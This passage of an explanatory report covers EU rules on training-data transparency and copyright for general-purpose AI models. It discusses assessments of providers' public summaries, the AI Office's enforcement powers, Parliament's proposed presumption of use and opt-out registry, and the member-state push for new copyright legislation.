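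The Commission met many of these objections. Providers report broad ranges, do not reveal the mix of sources and can keep private datasets confidential. For models released before August 2025, they may leave gaps if the information is unavailable or would be disproportionately hard to retrieve, as long as they explain why. Google was still worried about trade secrets when it announced on 30 July 2025 that it would sign the Code, but Agence Europe's *Google and xAI announce they will adhere to AI Code of Practice* links the company's reservations to the Act and the Code, not the template.

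The domain list is the main item that might still reveal something valuable. In Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* (2025), Zuzanna Warso and Paul Keller argue that large developers all train on roughly the same public web, so their lists would be nearly identical and expose no trade secrets. This is plausible, but nobody can test it until several large developers publish their lists.

### What providers have published

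In the same December 2025 article, Warso and Keller complained that OpenAI, Google and Mistral had released new models with only a short passage each about training data. OpenAI's passage for GPT-5 mentioned public information from the internet, data from third parties and material from users and human trainers. None of the three passages was nearly as detailed as the template requires.

Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) published the first systematic study, *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*. In January 2026 they found four summaries from smaller developers and none from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral or xAI. They also found a Microsoft document that resembled the template but was not described as a public summary.

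They assessed these five documents with 242 checks, each scored zero, half a point or one point before weighting for importance. They considered information transparent if it was clear, complete, consistent and correct, and useful if people could easily obtain and understand it.

| Model | Developer | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus | Swiss AI Initiative | 92.9% | 97.1% |
| Bielik v3 | SpeakLeash | 88.0% | 71.1% |
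| Bria 3.2 | Bria AI | 87.0% | 94.7% |
| SmolLM3 | Hugging Face | 82.5% | 86.0% |
| Phi-4 | Microsoft | 33.3% | 24.5% |

In its document, Microsoft answered a question about whether it had used public data with "Microsoft follows all relevant laws and regulations pertaining to personal information".

The scores measure how well developers filled in the form, and a high score does not prove that the answers are true. Blankvoort and colleagues also counted optional fields as mandatory, so a provider could lose points without breaking the law. Bria trained only on licensed data, so it had little to disclose. Gahntz, who works at Mozilla, had helped write the critical feedback on the January 2025 outline. The study therefore does not come from neutral observers, although its method is public.

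Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) argue in *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* that well-funded companies can surely complete a form that small open-source teams have managed. This is a strong reply to the complaint about cost, but the study's scores suggest that Apertus and SmolLM3 had no scraping of their own to report, so their developers did not have to compile the domain list, probably the most laborious part of the form. Still, a company that runs a large crawler should be able to count what it collected from each domain.

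The large developers began to publish later. The AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin, where Blankvoort and Pandit work, reported in *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) that it had found 39 summaries by 7 August 2026 and graded 38 of them. The average grade was about C for transparency and between C- and D for usefulness.

No provider had named the specific websites it crawled, so the list of 100,000 names in the example above was still hypothetical. Most providers mentioned Common Crawl without saying which version they had used, so publishers could not check the right version for their own pages. Mistral did not name its crawlers, and Google used one document for a family of models even where their training differed. The lab also criticised vague wording, such as Microsoft's statement that it "may use" a method to filter illegal content.

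Later that month the Commission contacted developers that had not published the form, as Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports. By early December the number of known summaries had roughly doubled. The AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency* lists 80 and has graded 64 of them. MiniMax was the only Chinese provider with a summary in August, but ByteDance, DeepSeek and Tencent now have them too.

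The large developers' grades are still poor. Every graded summary from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta received a D+ for usefulness, while Google's two and Mistral's five each received a C. The best grades went to small developers such as the French company Pleias. Of the 64 summaries, 27 received a D+ or lower for usefulness.

The lab also lists 46 models for which it found no summary but believes there should be one. That number is preliminary because one summary can cover several models. For example, OpenAI has published a summary for GPT-5.6 Luna but none for GPT-5.6 Sol. If Sol is a modified version of Luna trained on the same data, one summary may be enough, but OpenAI has not made clear whether Luna's summary also covers Sol.

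## Enforcement and the dispute over new legislation

Providers have had to meet the two copyright duties since 2 August 2025, but the AI Office has been able to enforce them only since 2 August 2026. For models that were on the market before 2 August 2025, providers have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

The Digital Omnibus, which amended the AI Act in July 2026, did not change these dates. It postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants, and Article 53 is not one of them.

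### What the AI Office can demand

Articles 91 to 93 of the AI Act let the Commission, acting through the AI Office, require documents and information from a provider. If these are not enough to judge compliance, the Office can evaluate the model and demand access to it, including its source code. It can then ask the provider to correct the breach and, if necessary, to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

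Under Article 101, a provider that intentionally or negligently breaks the rules can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The maximum is therefore €3 billion for a company with a turnover of €100 billion, and €15 million for any company with a turnover below €500 million. The same limits apply to a company that gives the Office false or incomplete information.

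Rightsholders benefit from these powers only indirectly. They receive no share of a fine, and the Office must keep companies' confidential information secret, so a publisher cannot use the Office to find out whether a model was trained on its articles. The Act gives a formal right of complaint to companies that build general-purpose models into their own products, but not to rightsholders. A publisher can still write to the Office and ask it to investigate.

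As of early December 2026, no fine was known for a breach of either copyright duty. The only reported step came in August, when the Commission approached developers that had not published a summary. A missing summary is the easiest breach to prove, because anyone can check whether one has been published. To show that a company ignored opt-outs, the Office would probably need the company's own crawling records.

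Other work on copyright has been voluntary. In March 2026, signatories of the Code of Practice met and compared how they handle infringing outputs and complaints. The Commission also plans a study of technologies that can prevent, detect and remove infringing AI-generated content, and wants to use the results in applying the Code's copyright chapter.

### What Parliament asked for

The European Parliament's resolution of 10 March 2026, *Copyright and generative artificial intelligence*, asks the Commission for much more than enforcement. It is not binding, and its position on new legislation is mixed. Paragraph 2 calls present copyright law insufficient for licensing works to AI developers and asks for an additional legal framework. Paragraph 15 asks for an urgent assessment of existing law "without presupposing the need for legislative revision". Members could therefore vote for the resolution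 whether they wanted a new law or doubted the need for one.

The strictest disclosure demand, an itemised list of every protected work used for training, appears only in recital Y, which is part of the preamble. In the numbered paragraphs, which contain the actual requests, Parliament asks for improvements to the template and for "transparency and source documentation" to be given to a trusted intermediary such as the EU Intellectual Property Office (EUIPO). It also wants crawlers that fetch content for chatbot answers to identify themselves to website operators, and AI companies to keep detailed records of this crawling. That would partly fill the gap the template leaves for news publishers.

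Parliament asks the Commission to examine whether there is a way to pay rightsholders immediately for past uses of their works. The sentence making this request refers to "such an obligation" without proposing one, which suggests that an earlier draft was firmer. Parliament opposes letting AI companies buy a global licence for a flat fee. It prefers voluntary licences, negotiated by rightsholders individually or through collecting societies, and insists that rightsholders remain free to refuse.

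Parliament also wants EU copyright law to apply to every generative model offered in the EU, wherever the developer trained it, and wants models that break this law kept off the market. This would give the French musician suing over copies made in California a much stronger position. It would also depart considerably from the usual territorial reach of copyright. Parliament bases the proposal on a recital of the AI Act, but a recital cannot by itself create such a rule.

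### The Commission's reply and the case for waiting

In its formal reply, the European Commission shares Parliament's aims but makes few commitments. It promises to examine the text and data mining exceptions in its review of the Copyright Directive, to assess whether the press publishers' right has helped publishers obtain licences, and to "explore the need for adjustments" to copyright law. On disclosure, it mostly describes the existing template, which it may revise based on experience.

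Emmanuelle du Chalard, who leads the copyright unit in Viola's department, was more specific at an event in Brussels in March. LexisNexis' *EU copyright and AI* (2026) quotes her as saying it was "premature to say whether a fresh legal instrument is required". She saw no need for new rights or exceptions, but could imagine updated rules on how rightsholders exercise and enforce their existing rights. LexisNexis presents her as hinting that a sweeping rewrite of the law might be unnecessary, though her quoted remarks leave more room for legislation than that.

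A rule that makes copying easier to prove would fit her description, while an automatic right to payment from AI companies would probably count as a new right. In 2024, Viola expressed a preference for enforcing existing rules when discussing AI regulation. That preference is compatible with her view, but he has not publicly endorsed it.

CCIA argues that the present rules suffice. There is a reasonable case for at least waiting, because the AI Office has had its powers for only four months, the Court of Justice has not yet ruled on Article 4, and the large developers' shared opt-out signal is not yet in use. A law drafted now could soon be addressing the wrong problem. But several of the largest developers have weakened this case by publishing their summaries late and filling them in badly.

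Authors' organisations do not believe enforcement will be enough. In July 2025 they and other rightsholders had already called on the Commission to revisit the Code and the template. Even if the AI Office enforced both duties perfectly, a songwriter would get only an opt-out policy and a general description of the training data, with no licence fee and often no proof that a developer had used her songs. *GESAC und Holzmüller werten EU-Rats-Vorstoß als „wichtiges Signal“ in Sachen KI-Regulierung* (Schlinger, 2026) reports that GESAC, the umbrella body of European authors' societies, welcomed the culture ministers' November push for new rules as an important signal.

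### The presumption of use

One of Parliament's proposals addresses the difficulty of proving infringement. Suppose a novelist has opted out and suspects that an AI company trained on her novel anyway. To sue for infringement today, she has to prove that she holds the rights and that the company copied the book, but the evidence of copying is on the company's servers.

The novelist can try to make the model reproduce passages, or look for her novel in a dataset the company admits to using. Neither may work, because a model can be trained on a book without being able to reproduce it, and the public summary need not name any books. A court can order the company to produce evidence, but under Article 6 of the EU directive on enforcing intellectual property rights, she must first present reasonably available evidence that supports her claim. She may therefore need some evidence of copying before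 she can get the rest. In its case against Google, Like Company had the same difficulty.

Paragraph 24 of Parliament's resolution would shift the burden of proof to the company if the novelist proved her rights and showed that the company had not fully met its transparency obligations. The court would then presume that the company had used the novel unless the company proved otherwise. If she won, whether through the presumption or with her own evidence, the company would also pay her reasonable legal costs.

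A company that has kept its training data can search it for the text of a novel. Photographs are harder to find because the same picture may exist in many cropped and resized copies. If a company has deleted its data, it may have nothing left to search. The court would also need some assurance that the search was complete. An independent expert could provide this by inspecting the data, but developers would worry about trade secrets. Parliament responds in recital Y that merely identifying the third-party content a company used does not reveal a trade secret.

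The presumption would establish only that the company used the work. The company could still argue that the mining exception in Article 4 allowed the use. If Szpunar is right that this exception generally covers training, an author who never opted out would gain little from the presumption, unless the company had copied her book from a pirate site. The presumption would most help a rightsholder who opted out properly but cannot show that the company used the work afterwards.

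How much the presumption would help depends on which obligations the company has to breach. Paragraph 24 refers to those "set out in this resolution", not to those in the AI Act. If they include the itemised list from recital Y, a company could complete the Commission's template perfectly and still have to disprove its use of any work whose owner sued. If lawmakers used the template instead, only companies with missing or inadequate summaries would face the presumption. The novelist would still have to prove that a company with a good summary had used her book, because such a summary can leave it out.

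Developers have reason to fear the broader version. One missing entry could expose a company to claims over works it never used, and the company might settle weak claims because searching its data and defending itself would cost more. Rightsholders want the presumption partly because these costs would make it cheaper for a company to disclose its sources or buy licences. Lawmakers could limit the presumption to the type of content the company failed to describe, so that an omission about books would support a presumption about books but not photographs. Parliament did not propose this limit.

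The Commission has neither accepted nor rejected the idea of a presumption. Its answer on transparency cites paragraph 24 in the heading but does not mention the presumption in the text. There the Commission undertakes only to explore "complementary mechanisms" that would help rightsholders obtain the information they need. Elsewhere in the reply it promises to investigate how to strengthen their position in enforcement, which could include a presumption.

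### A registry of opt-outs

An EU registry of opt-outs has broader support. Parliament asked the Commission to assess whether rightsholders need a tool for excluding their works using a small number of standard formats, and proposed that the EUIPO manage the registry. The Commission replied that it was already finishing a study on whether such a registry is feasible.

The Commission's version would use digital fingerprints. Software would calculate a code from the content of a song or picture, and the rightsholder would register that code. A developer would calculate codes for the items in its own dataset and remove any items whose codes matched a registered one. Unlike robots.txt, this could catch copies on websites the rightsholder does not control. But developers would have to check every item in very large datasets, and someone would have to make sure that people registered only works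 they owned.

The Berne Convention, the main international copyright treaty, also limits what the registry can do, because it forbids countries to make the enjoyment of copyright depend on formalities such as registration. The Commission therefore calls the registry a "complementary means" of opting out, and Parliament wants earlier refusals to remain valid. A developer could not assume that every unregistered work was free to use, and would have to check the registry in addition to robots.txt and other valid signals.

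Creative Commons' *Key Issues* (2026), a list of points on the Commission's autumn consultation, also proposes an EU registry and an agreed opt-out standard. Creative Commons, the non-profit behind a widely used set of open licences, complains that companies do not respect existing tools such as robots.txt. But it disagrees with many rightsholders about payment. It wants a levy to pay for a general fund for open information, without giving individual rightsholders a right to remuneration.

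### The review of the Copyright Directive

Article 30 of the Copyright Directive requires the Commission to review the directive, but no earlier than 7 June 2026. By March, officials were collecting evidence and sending questionnaires to the member states, and they expected an external study to appear before the end of the year. A public call for evidence followed.

The European Commission's *Targeted consultation on a potential initiative for a better copyright environment*, which ran from 29 September to 3 November 2026, went a step further. It has separate pages on licensing and enforcement for generative AI and on AI imitations of performers. The Commission was plainly considering more than a report on how the directive has worked, though "potential initiative" is cautious wording. Satellifacts' *Commission européenne / Droit d'auteur* (2026) reported that the Commission was looking towards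 "modifications ciblées", or targeted changes, to copyright law. That would be consistent with du Chalard's remarks in March.

National governments then increased the pressure. On 17 November, Euronews' *Germany and 10 other EU countries urge new copyright rules* (2026) reported that 11 states wanted the Commission to propose legislation. At a meeting of culture ministers in Brussels three days later, the number was 15, including France, Poland and Spain, according to Hesse's *KI und Urheberrecht* (2026). On 3 December, Satellifacts' *UE / Droit d'auteur* (2026) reported that 13 countries backed a German call to make AI companies pay creators. It is unclear whether some governments dropped out or the reports concern different texts.

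The exact number of supporting governments could matter, because the Council normally needs at least 15 of the 27 member states, representing at least 65% of the EU's population, to adopt a directive. Germany, France, Spain and Poland together have a little over half of the population, so the other supporters would have to make up the rest of the 65%. Governments that agree on the need for a law may also disagree about its details once the Commission proposes one.

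Payment is likely to be the hardest of those details. dpa-AFX's *Bundesregierung will KI-Anbieter zur Kasse bitten* (2026) reported that the German government proposed a European remuneration model in late November. Any such model has to specify whether payment replaces the author's permission. If it does, the novelist in the example would receive money but could no longer keep her book out of training, which Parliament says she must be able to do. If authors keep the right to refuse, developers would have to pay and still check for opt-outs.

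Parliament's culture committee took a more cautious line on 1 December, when it adopted recommendations for an AI strategy for the cultural and creative sectors by 21 votes to none, with three abstentions. Schlinger (2026), in *Europaparlament will KI-Strategie der EU auf menschliche Kreativität ausrichten*, reports that the committee wants a transparent licensing market, an assessment of how AI affects creators' bargaining power, and full compliance with copyright and transparency rules in publicly funded AI projects. The last demand would apply to the European models Viola hopes for, if they are publicly funded.

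The committee's rapporteur, the Portuguese Christian Democrat Hélder Sousa Silva, said the aim was to enforce existing rules, identify clear gaps and call for targeted legislation where necessary. The vote concerned the strategy, not the review of the Copyright Directive. The Kulturstaatsminister's *Eckpunktepapier FORTSCHRITTSAGENDA KULTUR + KI*, a German government paper, gives the strategy's announced date as the first quarter of 2027. By early December 2026 the Commission had not proposed any change to the directive.
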